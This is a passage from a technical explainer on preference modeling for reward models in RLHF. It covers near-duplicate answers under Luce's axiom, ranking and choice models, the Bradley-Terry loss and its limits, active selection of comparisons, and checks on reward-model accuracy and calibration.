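for any two sets $S$ and $T$ that both contain $i$ and $j$. The softmax satisfies it because the ratio is always $e^{r_i}/e^{r_j}$, whatever else is in the set.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why this is implausible for text. Suppose a language model guesses a person's favorite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the answers "dog" and "cat" have equal utility. If we add "feline", which means the same as "cat" and so has the same utility, the softmax gives each answer one third. But people who prefer dogs have no reason to switch, so "dog" should keep its half, while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. The odds of "dog" against "cat" should therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but Luce's condition requires them to stay the same.

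Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, in which a choice model wrongly predicts that painting some buses a different color will draw passengers away from other kinds of transport. The problem is hard to avoid with language models because almost any answer can be reworded without changing its meaning.

### How the majority's answer can lose

Xu and colleagues then show how the condition can reverse a score. Suppose 60% of people favor one kind of answer and 40% favor another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. Each annotator picks the best of three answers, two of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits its picks evenly, so its two answers get 30% each and the minority's answer gets 40%.

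The softmax can match these shares exactly, but only by giving the minority's answer the highest utility, $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$ above each of the others. A policy trained on that score would learn to give the answer that most people like less. If annotators had compared one answer of each kind, they would have split 60 to 40, and the majority's answer would have had the higher utility, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

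In simulations with these proportions, both standard RLHF and DPO learned the majority's kind of answer from pairs and the minority's kind from larger sets. Xu and colleagues also proved more generally that, with three or more answers per set and enough data, the score favors the minority's kind whenever the share of people who prefer the majority's kind is smaller than that kind's average share of the answers shown. This average counts only sets that contain both kinds.

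In their simulation, the starting model produced the majority's preferred kind of answer 80% of the time. With sets of four, by their formula, that kind needs support from more than 66% of people to get the higher score. With pairs, the threshold is always 50%, because every mixed pair contains one answer of each kind. A starting model that already gives mostly popular answers therefore makes the problem worse.

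They also tested this with real text, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The researchers also told GPT-4 to act as annotators who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%, and it chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. They trained one reward model on 800 queries, each with one answer from each system, and another on 800 queries, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 new pairs of answers, the first model matched the simulated annotators' choices about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when 30% of the choices go the other way. The second matched them less than 50% of the time.

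As before, three similar GPT-4 answers share 70% of the picks, so each gets about 23%, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment shows that a real reward model learns the reversed order from such data, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. It used no human annotators, and the researchers chose the three-to-one mix to produce the effect. They report that other prompts gave similar results.

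People do pick from larger sets outside the laboratory. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a language model suggests several replies to a support agent, whose choice then serves as feedback. In the data that Ziegler and colleagues collected in 2019, people likewise picked the best of four options.

A related failure can occur even with pairs, in methods that use the policy's own probability for an answer as its utility. Suppose there are 10 possible answers of the majority's kind and 100 of the minority's. To match a 60–40 split, each majority answer has to be 1.5 times as probable as each minority answer. But there are ten times as many minority answers, so the majority's kind gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long answers, since an idea that takes a thousand words can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten.

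### What a full ranking adds

Suppose instead that annotators rank all three answers, and order equally good ones at random. The 60% put the two majority answers first and the minority's answer last. The 40% put the minority's answer first. Give each majority answer a weight ($e^{r}$) of 1 and the minority's answer a weight of $w$. A ranking from the first group has Plackett–Luce probability $\frac{1}{2+w}\cdot\frac{1}{1+w}$, and one from the second group has probability $\frac{w}{2+w}\cdot\frac{1}{2}$. The average log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

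$$0.4 \ln w - \ln(2+w) - 0.6\ln(1+w).$$

It is highest where its slope is zero, which requires

$$\frac{0.4}{w} = \frac{1}{2+w} + \frac{0.6}{1+w}.$$

The solution is $w = 0.5$, since both sides then equal 0.8. The minority's answer gets half the weight of each majority answer, so the order is right again. The ranking helps because it records that annotators who put one majority answer first put the other second, above the minority's answer, which a single pick leaves out.

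The same calculation for the other ways of collecting and fitting the judgments gives these results.

| What annotators do | Likelihood | Weight of the minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one answer of each kind | Bradley–Terry | 0.67 |
| Pick the best of three | Softmax | 1.33 |
| Pick the best of three, with the winner paired against each loser | Bradley–Terry | 1.33 |
| Rank all three | Plackett–Luce | 0.50 |
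| Rank all three, with the ranking broken into pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.67 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a pick from a larger set into several pairs, which might be more robust. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) describes the usual conversion, which turns a win for $a$ over $b$ and $c$ into the pairs $a \succ b$ and $a \succ c$. This doesn't help in our example, because the minority's answer beats a given majority answer in 40% of the sets and loses to it in 30%, so its weight is still 1.33.

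The failure therefore comes from asking for a single pick when some of the answers are near-duplicates, and ranking all the answers avoids it. InstructGPT's annotators ranked all the outputs and its developers used the pairs those rankings implied, which in this example recovers the true 60–40 split. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) summarizes Xu and colleagues' result too broadly, as a general fault of reward models trained under the Bradley–Terry assumption.

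The Plackett–Luce model is still somewhat inaccurate on full rankings. A weight of 0.5 implies that a majority answer beats the minority's answer 67% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The model overrates the duplicated kind of answer, which can reverse the order in a close case. With two answers of one kind and one of another, the duplicated kind gets the higher score whenever more than 44% of people prefer it. With eight against one, the threshold falls to 33%. Breaking the ranking into pairs keeps it at 50%. The whole-ranking likelihood is more efficient when Luce's condition holds, but pairs from a full ranking are the safer choice when annotators see many near-duplicates.

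### Changing the noise

Replacing Gumbel noise with Thurstone's normal noise doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have equal utility and independent normal noise of equal variance, each still wins a third of the time. The problem comes from assuming the noise is independent. Someone who likes "cat" more than average will also like "feline" more than average, so the two answers should have correlated noise.

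Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved that when the noise is normal with arbitrary correlations, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal those correlations. This is easiest to see when all the options have the same average utility, because every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. Single picks from sets of three, which can distort a softmax fit, are enough to recover them. In the equal-utility case, "dog" wins about half of the three-way choices if "cat" and "feline" are almost perfectly correlated, and a third if the noise is independent.

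Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. But their model has a separate correlation for every pair of options, or 499,500 correlations for a thousand answers. Estimating them would require the same answers to appear in many sets. A language model usually produces new answers, so the correlations would have to be predicted from the text.

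The nested logit model, which McFadden introduced in 1978, is simpler. It groups similar options into nests and keeps Luce's condition only within each nest. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how far the members of a nest count as separate options. In the pet example, where all utilities are equal, "cat" and "feline" together get a share of $2^\lambda/(1+2^\lambda)$, which is two thirds when $\lambda$ is 1, as in the softmax, and approaches one half as $\lambda$ approaches 0. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* recommends nests of responses with similar meanings and describes their use in RLHF as, to its authors' knowledge, an open direction. Someone has to decide which answers belong together, and this can be hard. Two answers may give the same advice in different tones, and whether they count as duplicates depends on whether annotators care about tone.

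### Allowing ties

A developer who wants to keep ties can treat a tie as another possible result. For two answers with weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a common choice is to give the tie a weight of $\delta\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, where $\delta$ sets how often ties occur. If $\delta$ is 1, two answers of equal utility tie a third of the time, but answers with a utility gap of 4 tie 12% of the time.

*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) provides software for a version of the Plackett–Luce model that handles both ties among any number of items and rankings of only some items. The software also adds imaginary comparisons with a hypothetical item. Without them, an item that won every comparison would have an infinite estimated utility. These comparisons keep all the estimates finite but pull them closer together. Ties need at least one extra parameter, and the method assumes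 annotators who mark a tie mean the answers are about equally good. An annotator who marks ties to save time would make answers of different quality look similarly good.

### Ranked choice models

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) applies a wider family of choice models directly to the policy, extending DPO from pairs to a single pick from several answers and to rankings of the best few. One model is Plackett–Luce, stopped after the top few places. The other, Mallows-RMJ, ignores the size of the utility gaps. It assumes that each prompt has one central ranking of the answers, and that the chance of picking an answer shrinks by a factor $\phi$ for every answer in the set that ranks above it. If $\phi$ is 0.5, the probabilities for three answers are 57%, 29% and 14%. In any pair, the better answer wins 67% of the time, no matter how much better it is.

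They tested the methods on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reward model provided the rankings, and another language model judged the results. The table gives the win percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test questions, and a win means the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed GPT-4 answer.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
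|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on single pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett–Luce on the top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ on single pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ on the top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The second and third rows are the most relevant because both methods learned from the same rankings. Plackett–Luce did better than training on the implied pairs on all three measures. Part of that gap could come from how the pairs were batched, which mattered for InstructGPT.

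The headline gain was that Mallows-RMJ on the top two beat ordinary DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval 2. The lead fell to less than one point after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. With Gemma-2-9B-it, the method's length-adjusted score was lower than DPO's (55.6% against 58.0%). With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method had the best AlpacaEval 2 scores but trailed SimPO, another pairwise method, on Arena-Hard.

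Longer rankings did not clearly improve results. With five answers per prompt, ranking the top two gave the best AlpacaEval 2 scores and ranking the top three gave the best Arena-Hard score, though the differences were small. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order reliably. Since the rankings came from a reward model, the results don't show how well human annotators would order those places. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of answers per prompt but hardly depended on how many places were ranked.

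Mallows-RMJ would not fix the problem in the 60–40 example either. When annotators pick only the best of three answers, the best-fitting central ranking puts the most frequently picked answer first, which is again the minority's choice.

### Leaving the link function open

The link function is the curve that turns a utility gap into a probability of winning. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic function, which Christiano and colleagues modified by assuming a 10% error rate that they set by hand. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, requires only that the curve never falls as the gap grows, and otherwise lets the data determine its shape.

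He proposes three ways to train a policy under this assumption. The first refits the best increasing curve as training proceeds, which needs few assumptions but makes the training objective rough. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the data. It has a better guaranteed rate of learning, but it can't distinguish a utility from its negative, so the developer has to check afterwards that the policy hasn't learned to favour the worst answers. The third avoids estimating the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs, so that a clear preference should show a larger gap than a doubtful one. Its guarantees are weaker, and the practical version uses a logistic formula again.

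In a synthetic test with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the true curve. At the extreme, a gap of 0.5 gave only a 51% chance of winning, while a gap of 2 gave 94%. All the methods did well when the true curve was logistic. As it moved away from that shape, DPO's results got worse, while the smoothing method did best throughout. A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar pattern, although the pairs-of-pairs method was the most stable of the three. That experiment had only four repetitions and took its preferences from a reward model, and Kallus advises reading its results qualitatively.

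His approach protects against a wrong curve but still assumes that one curve applies to every prompt and every pair of answers. This assumption fails if annotators are consistent about arithmetic but divided about poetry, because the same utility gap would then produce different win rates.

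## Fitting the reward model

Annotators will never see most of the answers a language model produces, so the reward model has to compute a score from the text.

### The network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers that represents the passage so far, and its last layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with one that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a single score. Liu and colleagues write this as

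$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers for the prompt and answer, often taken at the final token, and $\eta$ holds the weights. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so $\phi$ changes along with the weights.

Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat models they would later score. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model could favor invented facts if it lacks information the chat model has. This concern seems reasonable, since a reward model can't penalize a false date that it has no means of detecting. *Llama 2* also reports that larger reward models were generally more accurate for the same amount of data. For InstructGPT, however, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for a policy with 175 billion, because it saved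 computing power and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a judgment. According to *RLBFF* (2025), this makes them roughly a hundred times slower than a network that returns only a score, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. Speed matters because training the policy requires scoring a very large number of answers.

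### The loss and its gradient

Let $y_w$ be the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ the other answer, and $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ the gap between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator's choice had probability $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta).$$

The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each of the network's parameters. Here it is

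$$\nabla L = -\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\bigr].$$

Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the network gave to the loser being preferred, so surprising judgments cause larger changes.

| Score gap | Predicted win rate of the chosen answer | Loss | Gradient weight |
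|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose a step changes only the last layer, the learning rate is 0.1, and the squared distance between the two answers' feature vectors is 4. If the gap is 0.5, the step widens it by $0.1 \times 0.38 \times 4 = 0.15$ and raises the predicted win rate from 62% to 66%. If the gap is 3, the step widens it by only 0.02.

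The bottom row of the table shows the effect of an annotator clicking the wrong button on an easy pair. The network gave the other answer a high probability, so the mistaken judgment has a weight of 0.95, enough to cancel the effect of twenty correct judgments on the same pair. Christiano and colleagues reduce this effect by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time.

### What comparisons cannot determine

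The loss depends only on differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it, and the constant can be different for every prompt. A trained network still gives each prompt some general level of score, but when annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, their judgments don't determine that level. If a poem scores 4 and an answer to a different prompt about taxes scores 2, this is not evidence that people would value the poem more.

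Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the scores of InstructGPT's reward model so that the answers written by annotators averaged zero. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the differences in score between prompts.

Developers sometimes need these levels anyway. When Meta trained its policy, it replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons within a prompt can't supply such a cutoff. Meta evaluated the cutoff on its safety test set, where 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

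A feature that never differs between the two answers in a pair also drops out of the loss. If both answers to every French prompt are in French, the comparisons can't show how much people mind getting an answer in English.

The scale of the scores depends on the assumed spread of the noise, but the actual spread may differ between annotators. Suppose a careful team of annotators picks the better of two answers 88% of the time and a hurried team picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is 2 for the careful team and 1 for the hurried one, although the answers are the same. A large gap can therefore reflect a strong preference or careful annotators.

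### Scores that grow without limit

If 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 choose the first, the training steps in each direction balance when the predicted win rate reaches 73%, at a score gap of about 1. With a single comparison, every step widens the gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.05 at a gap of 3 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. An answer that has won all its comparisons therefore has no finite best score. A network flexible enough to treat every pair separately would keep widening all the gaps and would memorize the annotators' mistakes along with their real preferences.

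Regularization penalizes extreme values, so the estimated gap between two scores stays finite but still grows with the evidence. If the penalty on a gap of $\Delta$ is $0.05\,\Delta^2$, the best estimate after one win is about 1.6, which means a predicted win rate of 84%. After ten wins out of ten, it is about 3.4, or 97%. The imaginary comparisons in Turner and colleagues' ranking software have the same effect. For neural networks, developers more often penalize large parameters, which limits the scores indirectly.

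The other common remedy is to stop training early. Meta made one pass through its data because longer training led to overfitting. The best stopping point can depend on the test. Kaufmann and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. Two passes gave the best results on new pairs from MultiPref, but a third improved the model's score on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. Most of that gain was in a category that tests whether answers stick to the prompt. The researchers suspect that the network was still learning to spot off-topic answers while it overfitted in other ways.

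### From a few players to many answers

Bradley and Terry's method was designed for comparing a small number of options many times. Chatbot Arena still uses it this way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, count 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, or over 26,000 per model.

Annotators usually compare each answer in a reward model's training data only once, so $N$ answers come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores reliably from random pairs requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to $N \log N$. More fundamentally, 40,000 comparisons of 80,000 different answers are like 40,000 leagues with two players each, and a result in one league gives no information about the players in another.

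Reward modeling avoids this problem by making the scores depend on shared features. In 1973 the statistician Springall extended the Bradley–Terry model so that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its measured attributes, much as McFadden did for transport. Fitting the model is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' attributes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) argues that this regression is a better foundation for reward modeling than the original 1952 method. Every comparison helps estimate the same parameters, and the model can score a new answer before anyone has judged it. However, the scores are only as good as the features. If the network represents a correct calculation and a wrong one in nearly the same way, their scores must also be nearly the same.

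Sun and colleagues proved that the regression can work with a neural network. They assume that a fixed embedding (a list of $d$ numbers) represents each prompt and answer, that the true utility is a smooth function of the embedding, and that training comes close enough to the best possible fit. The error in the predicted win rates then shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on it is proportional to

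$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is and $\alpha$ is a second regularity condition.

This result shows that the method is sound in principle, but it guarantees little for datasets of realistic size. The embeddings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions. If $(1+\alpha)\beta$ is 4, the exponent is about −0.001, so halving the bound would take about $2^{1025}$ times as much data. Reward models learn much faster than this, probably because the properties that matter to annotators vary along far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

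Large score gaps are much harder to estimate than small ones, because a small error in the predicted win rate $p$ produces an error in the score gap that is $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. An error of one percentage point in $p$ changes the gap by 0.04 score units when $p$ is 50%, but by 0.21 when $p$ is 95%.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that the size of the gaps between scores may not matter. Reward models are often used for best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Applying any increasing function to the scores doesn't change which answer is kept. For this purpose, a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency.

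They also prove that a model that predicts noisy judgments well enough must get most of the true order right. With their error parameter set to 0.05, the proof guarantees that the model orders at least about 80% of pairs correctly, but only if annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Two such annotators would agree about 94% of the time if their errors were independent, whereas annotators in the InstructGPT and summarization projects agreed about 72% of the time.

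The argument from order also has a limit, because the result of training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The ideal policy under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If three answers start out equally likely and $\tau$ is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 have the same order but give 94%, 5% and 2%. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly point out that choosing between a reliably mediocre option and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic requires knowing how bad the catastrophe is.

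If only the order of the answers matters, a reward model can be trained more simply. Sun and colleagues separate each pair, label one answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single answer. The score is the classifier's estimate of the log odds that the answer won. This method estimates how often an answer beats a typical rival, whereas the Bradley–Terry model accounts for which rival it faced. A mediocre answer that beat a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent answer that beat a good one. When the pairs are random, differences in the rivals' quality tend to average out.

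They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. An existing reward model acted as the annotator, with errors added so that 5% to 38% of its labels were wrong, and each new reward model learned from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They tested the new models with best-of-500 sampling, scored by the reward model that had supplied the labels. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when there were more errors. At a fixed, intermediate error setting, the classifiers did better at every dataset size.

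The researchers generated the errors with a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The model still did worse than the classifiers, probably because it is less robust to limited, noisy data. If human annotators' errors are independent and every pair has a right answer, annotators who agree 73% of the time are each wrong about 16% of the time, which is in the range where the classifiers did better. However, the experiments used small networks on fixed embeddings and no human judgments, so they do not settle which method is better for training a whole language model on human data.

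In the same experiments, comparisons between answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparisons between answers to the same prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the longer version of the paper, shows that two answers to different prompts differ more in utility on average, which makes them easier to label correctly.

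In theory, comparisons between responses to different prompts would also determine the reward level of each prompt. But a reward model can always compare a poem with an answer about taxes because it scores both, whereas a person may find the comparison meaningless. If that reward model was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, the levels it supplied were arbitrary too. Asking people to compare responses across prompts therefore still needs to be tested.

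### Using the strength of a preference

Meta built its annotators' ratings of preference strength into the loss for Llama 2:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - m).$$

The margin $m$ is larger when the preference is stronger. Meta tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for its four levels of preference strength, and also 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the preferred response's reward is already 3 higher, the comparison has a gradient weight of only 0.05 without a margin but 0.5 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin continues to widen the gap.

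*Llama 2* reports that the margin improved the accuracy of the helpfulness model, especially when the two responses were clearly different. With the margin, a gap of 3 between two scores no longer means a 95% win rate, because the size of the gap depends partly on numbers that Meta chose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew.

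*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025) describes another method, in which the network learns from the probability of a preference instead of a single winner. If three of four annotators choose the first answer, the target is 75%, and the loss is lowest at a score gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. The scores keep their usual meaning, and the best gap is finite unless the annotators are unanimous.

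Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank needs only the order of the preference strengths. It sorts the comparisons in a group from the strongest preference to the weakest and places an imaginary item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. It then applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the score gaps, treating each comparison as an option in a ranking. If the stronger preference has a gap of 1.7 and the weaker one a gap of 0.5, the observed order has probability 0.42. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.17, so training favors larger gaps for stronger preferences. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

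The method's success on synthetic data carried over only partly to human judgments. On MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison, the researchers tried three measures of strength:

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. It matched that model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The strength that annotators stated themselves added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
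- Response time performed poorly. Annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications, and the researchers suspect that this obscured the link between speed and strength.

The successful measure is expensive because several people must judge every pair. The experiment doesn't show whether the same money would have been better spent on single judgments of more pairs. Agreement also measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it, so four annotators may all agree when each has only a slight preference.

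### Which comparisons to collect next

When judgments are expensive, a developer can use the current reward model to decide which pairs to send to annotators. This is called active learning. A standard guide is the Fisher information, which measures how much a comparison is expected to narrow down the parameters. For the weights of the last layer, Liu and colleagues give it as

$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top,$$

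where $p$ is the predicted win rate and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two answers' features. The first part, $p(1-p)$, is largest when the result is a toss-up. The second part grows as the answers become more different.

Suppose a reward model has only two features, completeness and warmth, each with a current weight of 1. The last column gives the information summed over the two weights, which is $p(1-p)$ times the squared length of $\Delta\phi$.

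| Pair | Difference in completeness | Difference in warmth | Score gap | Predicted win rate | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% | 0.005 |
| One answer better on both | 2 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.23 |
| One more complete, the other warmer | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.47 |

The choice between the near-duplicates is nearly random, but it gives almost no information because they barely differ. The second pair differs a great deal, but the annotator's choice is predictable. The third pair is the most useful because the annotator must choose between completeness and warmth.

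After one pair of the third kind, a different kind of pair is the better choice, because a second of the same kind would measure the same trade-off again and leave the overall importance of the two features uncertain. A standard rule, D-optimality, chooses the set of pairs whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is 0 with a second pair of the third kind, 0.007 with the near-duplicates, and 0.27 with the pair that has one clearly better answer. The rule therefore selects that last pair, even though its label is predictable.

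*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One rule picked the pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50–50, and another picked those with the largest predicted gap. D-optimality and a version of it that accounts for earlier data gave the best and most stable results. Both worked better when the researchers collected fewer comparisons at a time and retrained the model more often.

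The judgments again came from an existing reward model rather than people. This matters because the formula treats close pairs as highly informative, but Stiennon and colleagues found that human annotators are less reliable on them, and random errors make a judgment less informative than the formula implies. The formula also treats the features as fixed, although they change when developers train the whole network. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is.

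Developers can also save money by using a language model as the judge, but the way they select pairs can then amplify the judge's biases. Suppose a judge overrates long answers about programming and underrates long answers in casual conversation, so that the two errors cancel over the whole dataset. They no longer cancel if the selection rule picks mostly programming questions. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate human utility and the judge's bias together. When they measure how informative a set of pairs is, they subtract the information that could equally reflect the bias. If the judge is known to overrate long answers, a pair whose better answer is also much longer becomes less valuable. Their rule also prioritizes the errors in the score that would change the policy most.

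Du and colleagues tested the rule on Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges. Compared with an otherwise identical rule that ignored the overlap with bias, it reduced the average loss from training a policy on the wrong scores by 29.1%. That loss is a proxy, because the true utilities behind the votes are unknown. The method also needs earlier judgments by both people and the judge to learn what the bias looks like, and the authors show that errors at this stage can make it perform worse than the rule that ignores the overlap.

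## Checking the reward model before using it

Before training a policy against a reward model, developers can check how well it predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it and whether its predicted win rates are accurate. They can also check how it handles unfamiliar prompts and answers, and which features of an answer change its score.

### The accuracy to expect on held-out comparisons

Developers usually set some comparisons aside before fitting, then count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. They need to set aside whole prompts, because if pairs from one ranking are in both the training and test sets, the model has already trained on some of the test answers. The test set also has to be fairly large, since with 1,000 comparisons an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points.

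No reward model can reach 100% accuracy, because annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, roughly the rate in the summarization and InstructGPT projects. The best possible predictor of one annotator's label always picks the answer that most annotators would choose. Its accuracy lies between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs.

For a given pair, let $q$ be the share of annotators who choose the more popular answer. The best predictor is right with probability $q$. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular answer or both choose the other one, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Both quantities are simpler in terms of the majority's margin, $d = 2q - 1$, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice:

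$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2}.$$

If agreement averages 73% over all pairs, the average of $d^2$ is 0.46.

- **Disagreement spread evenly.** Every pair has the same margin, $d = \sqrt{0.46} = 0.68$, so the predictor is right 84% of the time. No other distribution gives a higher accuracy, because the average of $d$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$.
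- **Disagreement concentrated in some pairs.** Annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. The predictor gets all of the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, or 46% + 27% = 73%. No distribution gives a lower accuracy, because $d$ is never more than 1 and so never less than $d^2$.

Repeated judgments of the same pairs can show whether disagreement is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. In the summarization project, taking the majority verdict of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If a researcher judges like one more annotator, agreement should rise to 78% when disagreement is evenly spread, but stay the same when it is concentrated in toss-ups, because a majority vote on a toss-up is equally likely to go either way. Disagreement in that project therefore seems to have been fairly even, which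 would put the ceiling at 80% or slightly higher.

The ceiling applies only if the test labels come from the same pool of annotators and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each judgment. A developer who tests only on pairs with strong preferences should expect a higher figure, like the 81% that Meta reported for its clearest comparisons.

### Calibration

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher score, while calibration also depends on the size of the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 predicts a 73% win rate, so if the reward model is calibrated, annotators choose the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of the held-out pairs with a gap near 1, and the predicted and observed rates roughly match at other gaps too.

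Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged, but the predicted win rate for a pair with a gap of 1 would rise from 73% to 88%. When developers train the policy, doubling the scores would have the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

The Brier score, a common summary measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If annotators choose an answer 70% of the time, a prediction of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A prediction of 90% has an expected score of 0.25, no better than predicting 50% for every pair. The measure penalizes overconfidence even when the reward model picks the answer most annotators choose.

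Published figures on calibration are scarce. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) give a Brier score of 0.07 for the most accurate reward model they tested. But they calculated this score against a ranking of 20 language models, so it concerns confidence about which language model is better overall. It doesn't show whether the reward model's predictions for single pairs of answers are calibrated.

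If a reward model is equally overconfident everywhere, the developer can divide all its scores by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons. If the model is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about arithmetic, a single constant can't correct both, so it makes sense to check calibration separately for each kind of prompt.

Calibration also matters when several answers are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. It correctly ranks both rainbow colors above "brown", but the gap between "red" and "green" is three times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would do more to make the policy say "red" than to stop it saying "brown". The test therefore also checks whether the gap between correct and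 incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

### New prompts and the policy's own answers

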